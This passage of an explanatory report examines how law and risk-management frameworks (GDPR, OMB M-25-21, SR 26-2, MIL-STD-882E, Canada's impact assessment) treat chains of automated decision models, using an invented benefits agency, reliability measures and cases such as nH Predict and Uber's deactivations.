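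A narrower reading would have left the applicant with little protection. Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA because it did not refuse the loan itself, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The same problem arises wherever a specialist company produces a score and another organisation acts on it.

The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. How often people agree with a model is only a rough guide to how much they rely on it. Suppose the invented agency had its clerk decide each flagged case before any payment stopped. No more than a quarter of the flags are right, so a clerk who judged the cases well would reject most of them. A clerk who confirmed 95% would almost certainly be relying on the flag. But a lender's staff might confirm 95% of a model's rejections because the model was accurate and they reached the same view from the files.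 To find out whether staff rely on the score, the lender could give them some files without it and compare their decisions with and without the score.

The ruling concerned a prediction about a person. Treating the document reader's income figure as a decision would go much further, and the court did not consider that question. The GDPR separately gives claimants the right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, but they would first have to discover the mistake.

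A recent case involved a chain with no human decision-maker. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, had received a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had deactivated some drivers' accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. These decisions affected drivers significantly because blocked drivers could not earn money through the platform.

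The fine covers practices that Uber used from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, according to Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*. Uber said it would appeal. It told Reuters (*Netherlands*, 2026) that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute decisions.

The temporary deactivations resemble the invented agency's suspensions, which also take effect before anyone reviews the case. If the Dutch authority's reasoning is upheld on appeal, the clerk's later review would not turn the suspension into a human decision. The agency would then have to have the clerk review each case before the suspension takes effect or rely on one of the exceptions, most likely a law that authorises automatic suspension and protects claimants. Article 22 can apply to the suspension rule even though the AI Act does not treat that rule as an AI system.

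### American tests of reliance

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to follow practices such as testing before use and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services.

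"Principal basis" suggests a larger role than "material influence". The invented agency's scorer would meet this test, but the reader and the matcher probably would not, because each supplies only some of the scorer's inputs. The wording could also miss influence that several models share. If the agency replaced its scorer with five models that each contributed a fifth of the final score, together they would determine every suspension, but an official could argue that none of them was a principal basis. An official who treated the combined score as the output would reach the opposite conclusion. The Commission's rule on joint outputs addresses this case directly.

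Colorado's 2024 AI act set a lower threshold. It covered a system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, as a misread income can. But the act exempted narrow procedural tasks, as the EU's does, and had no comparable rule on joint outputs, so the income-reading model might still have been exempt. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect. In 2026 the state moved to replace it with narrower rules on automated decision-making, centred on whether an output materially influences the decision.

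California's privacy regulator chose a much narrower test. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. The rules apply when a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the regulator dropped this.

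California's employment-discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, are broader than its privacy rules. They apply to a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or facilitates a human decision about one. The employment rules would cover a model that ranks job applicants for a recruiter who then reads every file, but the privacy rules might not.

| Law or rule | What brings a model within it | Effect of having a person decide |
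|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | A listed use, unless an exemption applies; joint outputs count together | None on its own |
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision, or a score on which someone else draws strongly | Takes the decision outside, unless the person draws strongly on the score |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | An output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | None if the output is still a principal basis |
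| Colorado's 2024 act | An output that assists a consequential decision and could alter it | None on its own |
| California's privacy rules | An output that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the decision outside if the person's review meets three conditions |

Tests that depend on a person's involvement give organisations a reason to add a reviewer, even one who seldom changes anything. California's three conditions are meant to prevent this, and the SCHUFA ruling limits the practice in the EU. A regulator applying either must find out what the reviewer does in practice, which is harder than reading a description of the system's purpose.

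### Self-classification and the cost of assessing everything

Under the AI Act, providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and they have an incentive to decide that they are, because an exemption saves them a lot of work. New York City's law on hiring software shows the risk. Since 2023 it has required bias audits for tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, and employers judge whether theirs do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer might have no such tool or might have decided that its tool was not covered.

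The AI Act has safeguards that should reduce this problem. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before it puts the system on the market, register the system and give its assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can order it to correct a wrong classification and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. Registration at least lets outsiders see which systems providers claim are exempt, which Wright and colleagues could not do in New York.

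The registration duty covers only systems with a listed use. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a product as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A company that sells a general document reader may therefore have to register it. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes high-risk uses.

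That answer could impose duties on much harmless software, which is also the main objection to assessing whole chains. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* warns that a business that classifies too much as high-risk faces unnecessary costs and may miss its market. Small suppliers might stop selling to public bodies. Staff could also spend time documenting a tool that standardizes addresses instead of examining the scorer. The exemption for separable parts may not help much, because almost every upstream component feeds a downstream one, as when the address tool feeds the matcher, which feeds the scorer.

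Supporters of whole-chain assessment can reply that the duties apply to the combined system, so its provider need not fully assess every part. If a test of the whole chain showed that the address tool hardly ever changes a flag, the provider could record that result and concentrate on the other models. The act also lets smaller companies use simplified technical documentation. This reply is weaker for a supplier whose general product counts as high-risk on its own, because that supplier must meet the full duties without knowing which chains its product will join.

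The case for assessing the whole chain is strong at the invented agency, because a reviewer who tested only the scorer, on claims with correct inputs, would miss every wrong flag that the reader and the matcher add. Even when all three models count as one high-risk system, the agency still has to decide which of them to examine most closely.

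## Scoring models by consequence, influence and reversibility

An organisation with many models needs a way to decide which ones to test most. American bank supervisors, the US military and the Canadian government have each published a method. The bank and military methods rate individual pieces of software, while the Canadian one usually rates a system as a whole.

### Materiality in American banks

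In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on models. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

A bank that follows SR 26-2 starts with a model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, assumptions and data quality. The bank then considers the model's exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the output) and its purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a legal requirement or control its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither.

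Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, or importance. The bank judges the model's overall risk from its inherent risk and materiality, but the guidance contains no formula or cut-off for this. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes in use that would make it matter more. A material model gets more rigorous testing and oversight. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed.

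The agencies also advise banks to assess aggregate risk, which arises when models share data, assumptions or methods, or when they depend on one another, as they do in a decision chain.

But parts of a mixed chain fall outside the guidance. Suppose a bank used a chain like the invented agency's to freeze accounts suspected of fraud. The guidance would cover the scorer but not the rule that freezes every flagged account, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. They also exclude generative AI, so a document reader built on a general-purpose language model would probably be excluded too. The bank's aggregate assessment could then leave out both the source of a false income figure and the step that acts on it. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for excluded tools.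 OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The definition of harm is a bigger problem for anyone outside banking. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account, the customer may miss a rent payment, but the bank loses little unless the customer leaves, sues or complains to a regulator. A benefits agency that copied this definition could rank a model that overpays people as riskier than one that wrongly stops their payments.

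The new guidance is also looser than the old. According to a comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no schedule. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. SR 11-7, however, mentioned materiality without explaining how to assess it. The agencies say that the revision draws on supervisory experience and industry feedback, but they cite no data on whether banks that rank models this way have fewer failures.

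### Control and severity in military software

Engineers often rank hazards by multiplying how bad an accident would be by how likely it is. For software, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has, because the probability that one software function will fail is very hard to estimate.

The other input is the severity of the possible accident. A catastrophic accident could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents include injuries that make someone miss a day of work, and negligible ones are less serious. An engineer looks up the two inputs in a table to get a number from 1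 to 5, called the software criticality index.

| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can step in before the harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
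| 4. Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines what safety work the developers must do. Software at 5 needs none. At 4 they run safety tests. At 3 they test in depth and analyse the requirements and architecture, at 2 they also analyse the design, and at 1 they also analyse the code. If a team skips the work for an index of 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then pay for the work or formally accept that risk.

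To use the table, the invented agency would need its own definitions of severity, because the military ones have no category for a family that loses its income. Suppose it treats several weeks without payment as critical. The scorer's index is then 1, because the suspension takes effect before the clerk sees the case, which gives the scorer autonomous control. The agency could raise the index without changing the scorer's accuracy. The index would be 2 if the clerk had time to review each flag before payment stopped, and 3 if no payment could stop until the clerk ordered it and independent checks backed up the clerk.

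The document reader is harder to classify. It only supplies information, which suggests "influential" and an index of 4. But that category is for information that goes to an operator, whereas the reader's output goes straight to the scorer. Nobody can step in between a misread payslip and the suspension it causes, so the reader arguably has almost as much control as the scorer. The Department of Defense supports this view. It bars software that carries safety-significant data from the "no safety impact" category, and it says engineers should reassess older functions that become part of a larger system, checking whether their connections to other parts could influence accidents.

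Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in the US Navy paper *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, point out that engineers can read ordinary code and check each branch, but cannot do this with a trained model. A model at the top of the table, with an index of 1, would therefore probably fail to meet the standard however much its developers spent. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing the model's control or the severity of the harm it can cause until better methods of analysis exist. They admit this is often difficult, because the model may be the only part of the system that examines the data. For the invented agency, their advice would mean changing what happens after a flag before spending more on the scorer.

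### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, before they put an automated decision system into use. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including up to 55 for data and up to 52 for impact. The impact questions cover rights, health, income, how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. The remaining points are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

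Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department scores at least 80% on these questions, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75% and IV above that.

Suppose a benefits system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at level III. If the department also scores 62 points for mitigation, the system's risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system moves to level II.

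That change would matter a great deal, as the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* show:

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Outside experts consulted | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | None | Can be automatic | None |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | At least one | Can be automatic | None |
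| III | Continuing and hard to reverse | At least one | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Permanent | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

Departments can publish details of the system in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Staff training also increases with the level, from none at level I to recurring courses with proof of completion at level IV.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened senior officials' accountability and the requirements for testing and monitoring. Its 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, still required a human decision at levels III and IV. The draft also proposed that a senior official approve systems at the two lower levels and that departments record each time a person overrides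 a system.

Of the three methods, Canada's gives the most explicit weight to reversibility and to effects on the person concerned. But because it adds points, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points out of 169 and be at level II. No real system would score quite like that, but even a severe decision needs points from other areas to reach the higher levels.

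The directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace it, so it would still apply to the invented agency despite the clerk's involvement. However, the agency would probably assess the chain as one project, and the resulting level would indicate how much care the whole chain needs but not which model needs it most.

### How much one component's errors matter

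Reliability engineers have a measure for comparing the parts of a system. Zygmund William Birnbaum, a mathematician, proposed it in the late 1960s. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, expresses it as

I(i) = ∂Q/∂qᵢ,

where Q is the probability that the whole system fails and qᵢ is the probability that component i fails. It is the rate at which Q changes when qᵢ changes and everything else stays the same. It also equals the system's failure probability when component i certainly fails minus its failure probability when component i certainly works.

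For the invented chain, let Q be the probability that the scorer flags an eligible claim. Let r, m and s be the error rates of the reader (1%), the matcher (0.5%) and the scorer on correct inputs (5%). As before, the scorer flags 60% of eligible claims with a false input. If the errors are independent, the share of claims with correct inputs is (1 − r)(1 − m), so

Q = s(1 − r)(1 − m) + 0.6[1 − (1 − r)(1 − m)].

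This gives 5.8%, or about 5,700 of the 98,000 eligible claims. Q is 60% if the reader model always fails and 5.275% if it never fails, so the model's Birnbaum importance, which is the difference between the two, is 0.547. The table shows the same calculation for each model.

| | Error rate | Birnbaum importance | Extra wrong flags if the error rate rises by one percentage point | Wrong flags avoided if the model made no errors |
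|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 1% | 0.547 | 536 | 536 |
| Record matcher | 0.5% | 0.545 | 534 | 267 |
| Risk scorer | 5% | 0.985 | 965 | 4,827 |

The last column shows what Rausand calls improvement potential, the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the component's current error rate. It is by far the largest for the scorer, so better accuracy there could prevent the most harm today. Birnbaum importance does not depend on a component's own error rate, and on that measure the reader and the matcher are more than half as important as the scorer. If a software update raised the reader's error rate from 1% to 5%, the chain would wrongly suspend about 2,100 more people a year. The agency should therefore check the reader after every update, even though improving it now would prevent relatively few errors.

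The measure also depends on how the chain is arranged. If the agency added a second, equally accurate reader with independent errors, and a false income got through only when both were wrong, the importance of each reader would fall from 0.547 to about 0.005. But Rausand warns that the original definition does not work when components fail together, as two readers might on a blurred scan. An agency that relied on the 0.005 figure would then check the readers far too little.

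Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates of the error rates, calculating the importance of each component, and then collecting better data on the ones that matter most. This suits an agency that has never measured how its scorer responds to a misread income. But the importance measure treats every failure as equally bad and doesn't account for how long an error lasts or whether anybody notices it.

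### An illustrative ranking of the three models

Many organisations score each of those considerations and multiply the scores. The common version in engineering is the risk priority number. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) explains that an analyst scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. Scores of 5, 3 and 6 give a priority of 90.

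The ranking below applies the same idea to the invented agency, with scores from 1 to 5. The scores are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

- **People harmed:** one point for every 1,000 wrong suspensions a year that a perfect version of the model would avoid, rounded up.
- **Severity:** 3 for all three models, because each can cost someone several weeks' income.
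- **Reversibility:** 2 if the clerk can put things right within the agency, and 3 if someone must also correct a record elsewhere. A wrong link to another department's database may need both.
- **Detectability:** 2 if an ordinary review of the file would reveal the error, 3 if someone must compare the file with the original payslip, and 4 if someone must investigate records outside the agency. A 5 would mean that nobody could find the error.
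- **Downstream users:** the number of later steps that depend on the output. The reader and the matcher each affect the scorer, the suspension rule and the clerk. The scorer affects only the rule and the clerk.

| | People harmed | Severity | Reversibility | Detectability | Downstream users | Product | Product with detectability counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 | 162 |
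| Record matcher | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 108 | 432 |
| Risk scorer | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 120 | 240 |

In the simple product, the scorer ranks first, just ahead of the matcher. If the agency gives more weight to hard-to-detect errors by multiplying by the detection-difficulty score a second time, the matcher moves well ahead.

A good argument for the extra weight is that the clerk, who sees every flag, can correct some of the scorer's mistakes but may miss the matcher's. A claimant linked to a stranger's records may look guilty to the clerk too, and the agency may then record the suspension as correct and use it to train the next scorer. Undetected errors also make the "people harmed" score too low, because a real agency can count only the errors it finds. We can count the matcher's 267 wrong flags here only because the example specifies its error rate.

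But the extra weight can also lead reviewers to focus on the wrong model. The scorer still causes about 18 times as many wrong suspensions as the matcher, so an agency that spent most of its budget on the matcher would not help most of the people it harms.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

The scores in the table are ordinal, which means they show order but not the size of the differences. An error with a detectability score of 4 is harder to find than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as hard. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that multiplying such scores has no mathematical basis.

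The agency's choice of labels for a scale can change the ranking. Suppose it labels its five levels of detectability 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5. The order of the levels is the same and no fact about any model has changed. Yet the simple product for the matcher rises from 108 to 216, while the scorer stays at 120, so the matcher now comes first.

The product can also hide important differences. On the usual scale from 1 to 10, 24 combinations of scores give a risk priority number of 120. A rare failure with the worst severity (10 × 2 × 6) gets the same priority as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 6). *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on computer security risks, shows that two scenarios with the same multiplied score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. In the invented ranking, the reader and the matcher both score 1 for people harmed, although the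 reader causes twice as many wrong suspensions. The ranking also counts the reader's influence on the scorer twice, because the number of people harmed already includes it.

People who use the method know about these problems. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns safety checks in particle radiotherapy, uses risk priority numbers but acknowledges that multiplying the ratings is not formally valid and that averaging them across raters is unjustified.

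One remedy is to use a table like the military one instead of multiplying scores. The military table's designers had to decide directly how to treat, for example, semi-autonomous software that could cause a critical accident, and others can challenge that decision. But a table still puts unlike cases in the same cell.

Measuring harm in real units is a better remedy where the data exist. The Department of Defense generally prefers measured frequencies to verbal categories when it assesses the probability of accidents. The invented agency could count the days that eligible people go without payment. Suppose a wrong suspension lasts an average of 14 days when the scorer caused it, 30 when the reader did and 90 when the matcher did.

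| | Wrong suspensions a year | Average length | Days without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 536 | 30 days | 16,080 |
| Record matcher | 267 | 90 days | 24,030 |
| Risk scorer | 4,827 | 14 days | 67,578 |

The scorer ranks first by a wide margin. The matcher would overtake it only if its errors lasted more than about 253 days on average. The agency could check this by tracing a sample of suspended claims to find what caused each suspension and how long it lasted. Days without payment are an imperfect measure, because the ninetieth day without income is probably worse than the first. But officials who disagree about the ranking would at least know what evidence could settle it.

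### Owners who score their own models

Owners who score their own models have an incentive to rate them low, as do providers who classify their own systems under the AI Act. In Canada, the senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for completing its assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that the effectiveness of such assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

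The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat adds to the problem by instructing departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question on the questionnaire. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate risk when the question is about risk. A department that has never investigated whether its decisions are hard to reverse could get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found that they are.

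Outside review is the main remedy. Canadian departments must publish their assessments, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) requires expert review at levels II, III and IV. But a department that scores its own system at level I avoids that review, so the experts never see the cases where a low score is most in doubt. The 2023 directive also asked experts to review the system but did not mention the questionnaire. In its 2024 draft, the Government of Canada proposed that they review both. It would also help if someone outside the department checked a random sample of level I assessments.

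Banks rely on effective challenge for the same purpose. The Federal Reserve warns that the interests of people who develop models may conflict with those of people who validate them, but leaves banks to decide how to manage these conflicts. SR 11-7 was more specific and, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, suggested linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews and how critical and unbiased they were. At the invented agency, effective challenge could mean that the scorer's manager supplies the test results and a separate team assigns the scores.

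### Ratings that go out of date

A rating applies to one particular use of a model, and that use can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the invented agency first bought its document reader to sort incoming post. A mistake would only send a letter to the wrong desk, so the agency rated the reader low-risk. Two years later, another team connected the reader to the scorer. Its error rate was still 1%, but its errors now caused more than 500 wrong suspensions a year.

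All three methods address reuse. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider further analysis and review existing controls when they extend a model beyond its original purpose. The military standard advises reassessing older functions in a larger system, which would apply to the reader. Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in changing conditions or are at level III or IV.

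These rules work only if someone notices the change. The team that owns the reader may not know that another team has started using its output, and the team that owns the scorer may assume that the old rating still applies. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models. The invented agency could adapt this practice by giving each use of a model its own entry and rating. The reader's entry for sorting post would stay low-risk, but the scorer's use of the reader would need a new rating before anyone connected the two.

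## What human reviewers catch and miss

Ratings help the invented agency choose which models to test, but they don't help a claimant whose payment has already stopped. Only the clerk can lift a suspension. With the reader's and the matcher's errors included, the chain raises about 7,300 flags a year, and about 5,700 of them are wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

As the studies of overrides showed, the clerk needs information the scorer did not have, so the file must include the original payslip as well as the extracted income. To catch a wrong link, the clerk would also need access to another department's database.

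A full-time clerk works about 1,650 hours a year, which leaves less than 14 minutes to check each flag. If a proper review includes a phone call and takes half an hour, one clerk can complete 3,300 a year, and the other 4,000 flags go unchecked.

The clerk must also have the authority to lift a suspension and be able to use it without fear of punishment. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a probability p that a flagged claim is ineligible. Wrongly lifting the suspension costs the clerk A (a reprimand, say), and wrongly leaving it in place costs B. A clerk who only wants to stay out of trouble will lift the suspension when

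pA < (1 − p)B, which means p < B/(A + B).

If the penalty for wrongly lifting a suspension equals the penalty for wrongly leaving one in place, the clerk lifts every suspension that is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for wrongly lifting one is nine times as large, the clerk lifts a suspension only when the chance that the claim is ineligible is below 10%. That chance is 22% for the average flagged claim, so without further evidence the clerk leaves every suspension in place. If nobody ever notices the suspensions that a clerk wrongly leaves in place, the clerk faces no penalty for them and never lifts one.

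The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar list in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real power to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Performance targets can undermine those intentions. The EDPS recounts that targets in Australia's robodebt scheme rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and that many staff processed the notices without a proper review.

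### How automation bias arises

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence should raise doubts. A clerk makes an error of commission by leaving a suspension in place despite a payslip that contradicts it, and an error of omission by ignoring signs of a problem because the system raised no alert.

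Trusting the machine is often reasonable at first, because organisations usually install one to do some task better than their staff can. They then ask the same staff to check its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this irony in 1983 and concluded that the person monitoring the machine has an impossible task. People also become less alert if the machine is nearly always right. By contrast, most of the flags the invented clerk sees are wrong, but the clerk can't know this without learning how cases turn out.

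Expertise does not prevent automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Green cites research in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that relying on an AI system becomes the sensible choice for each employee when staff are short of time and managers measure output. In Spatola's own research, people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think a problem through. When it later gave them bad guidance, they missed even obvious errors.

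Even a good reviewer misses many more errors when they defer to the scorer. Suppose the invented clerk recognises 80% of wrong flags when examining a file properly. A clerk who examines every file leaves 1,140 of the 5,700 wrong suspensions in place, while one who accepts half the flags without looking leaves 3,420. A clerk can also recognise a mistake and leave it alone for fear of a reprimand. Training in how the scorer fails might help clerks who trust it too much, but it would not remove that fear.

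### The nH Predict case

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over how its reviewers used a prediction. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the government's health benefits for older people. These plans may cover rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this care and reviews whether coverage should continue.

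naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. It also estimates how far the patient will recover and what help they will need after leaving.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the reviewers. About 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, follow patients' progress. They can approve cover, but only the medical directors, about 122 doctors, can deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director. UnitedHealth says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's estimate to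 plan a patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing the case.

The patients and their families allege that the estimate decided cases in practice. Their lawyers contend in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who did not follow it. Most of the patients lost coverage after 8 to 19 days of care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, lost his after about 19 days in 2022, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

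The strongest reported evidence of pressure on staff is a naviHealth target for keeping rehabilitation stays close to the length the tool projected. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the company's internal documents set the 2023 target at within 1% of the projected days. The health news site STAT, which investigated the tool in 2023, reported that the earlier target was 3%. For an estimated stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five. Recovery is not that predictable, so a coordinator could meet such a target for each patient only by managing the stay to fit the estimate. If the target applied to an average across patients, a longer stay for one would require a shorter stay for another. Either version would discourage a coordinator from disagreeing with the tool, but neither proves that a doctor ended anyone's cover because of the target.

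The plaintiffs' lawyers also cite a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the allegation, since naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019. But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so these figures don't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to the tool.

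The tool could also affect who loses cover even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate. A doctor can end cover only after a case comes up for review, and the estimate helps determine when that happens. As an invented example, suppose doctors wrongly end cover in 5% of reviews and never see the estimate. A patient's chance of wrongly losing cover rises from 5% with one review to about 19% with four. To check for this effect, researchers would need to compare the dates when coordinators referred cases with the discharge dates the tool projected.

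No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), Judge John Tunheim held in February 2025 that federal law barred most of the claims but let two contract claims continue. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

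Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over far more evidence, including documents analysing nH Predict. The order also covers the performance and pay records of coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether UnitedHealth rewarded staff for agreeing with the tool.

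The case is not close to trial. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a trial-ready date of December 2027 and gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. These dates may have moved, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines.

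### Why 97% is not an error rate

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Many people now quote its figures alongside the lawsuit. The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth processed half of the requests.

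| | Share of requests denied | Share of appealed denials that insurers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| naviHealth | 14% | 97% |
| Insurers that processed requests themselves | 11% | not given separately |
| Other contractors | 9% | not given separately |
| All requests | 12% | 95% |

The 97% covers only appealed denials. Across all the insurers, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials. If the same share applied to naviHealth, 1,000 requests would produce 140 denials and about 25 appeals, of which about 24 would succeed. Nobody would test the other 115 denials, so the share of naviHealth's denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 115 were correct, to more than 99%, if all were mistaken. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be well below 97%. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the appeal included new documents,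 in which case the first reviewer's decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

The lawsuit's widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has the same flaw. The plaintiffs derived that figure from the share of challenged denials that insurers reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

HHS OIG questions whether insurers train and oversee their contractors enough, but it does not attribute the denials to an algorithm. UnitedHealth Group maintains that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period the inspector general studied. It also maintains that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny those requests. The lawsuit mostly concerns a separate decision about when to end coverage for patients already in a facility.

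The figures are still a reason for serious concern about the review process. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed. If UnitedHealth is right that doctors made every denial without the tool, having a doctor decide was not enough to prevent those denials.

### Two experiments with biased advice

The nH Predict case cannot show how reviewers would have decided without the estimate. Experiments can test this because researchers control who sees the advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

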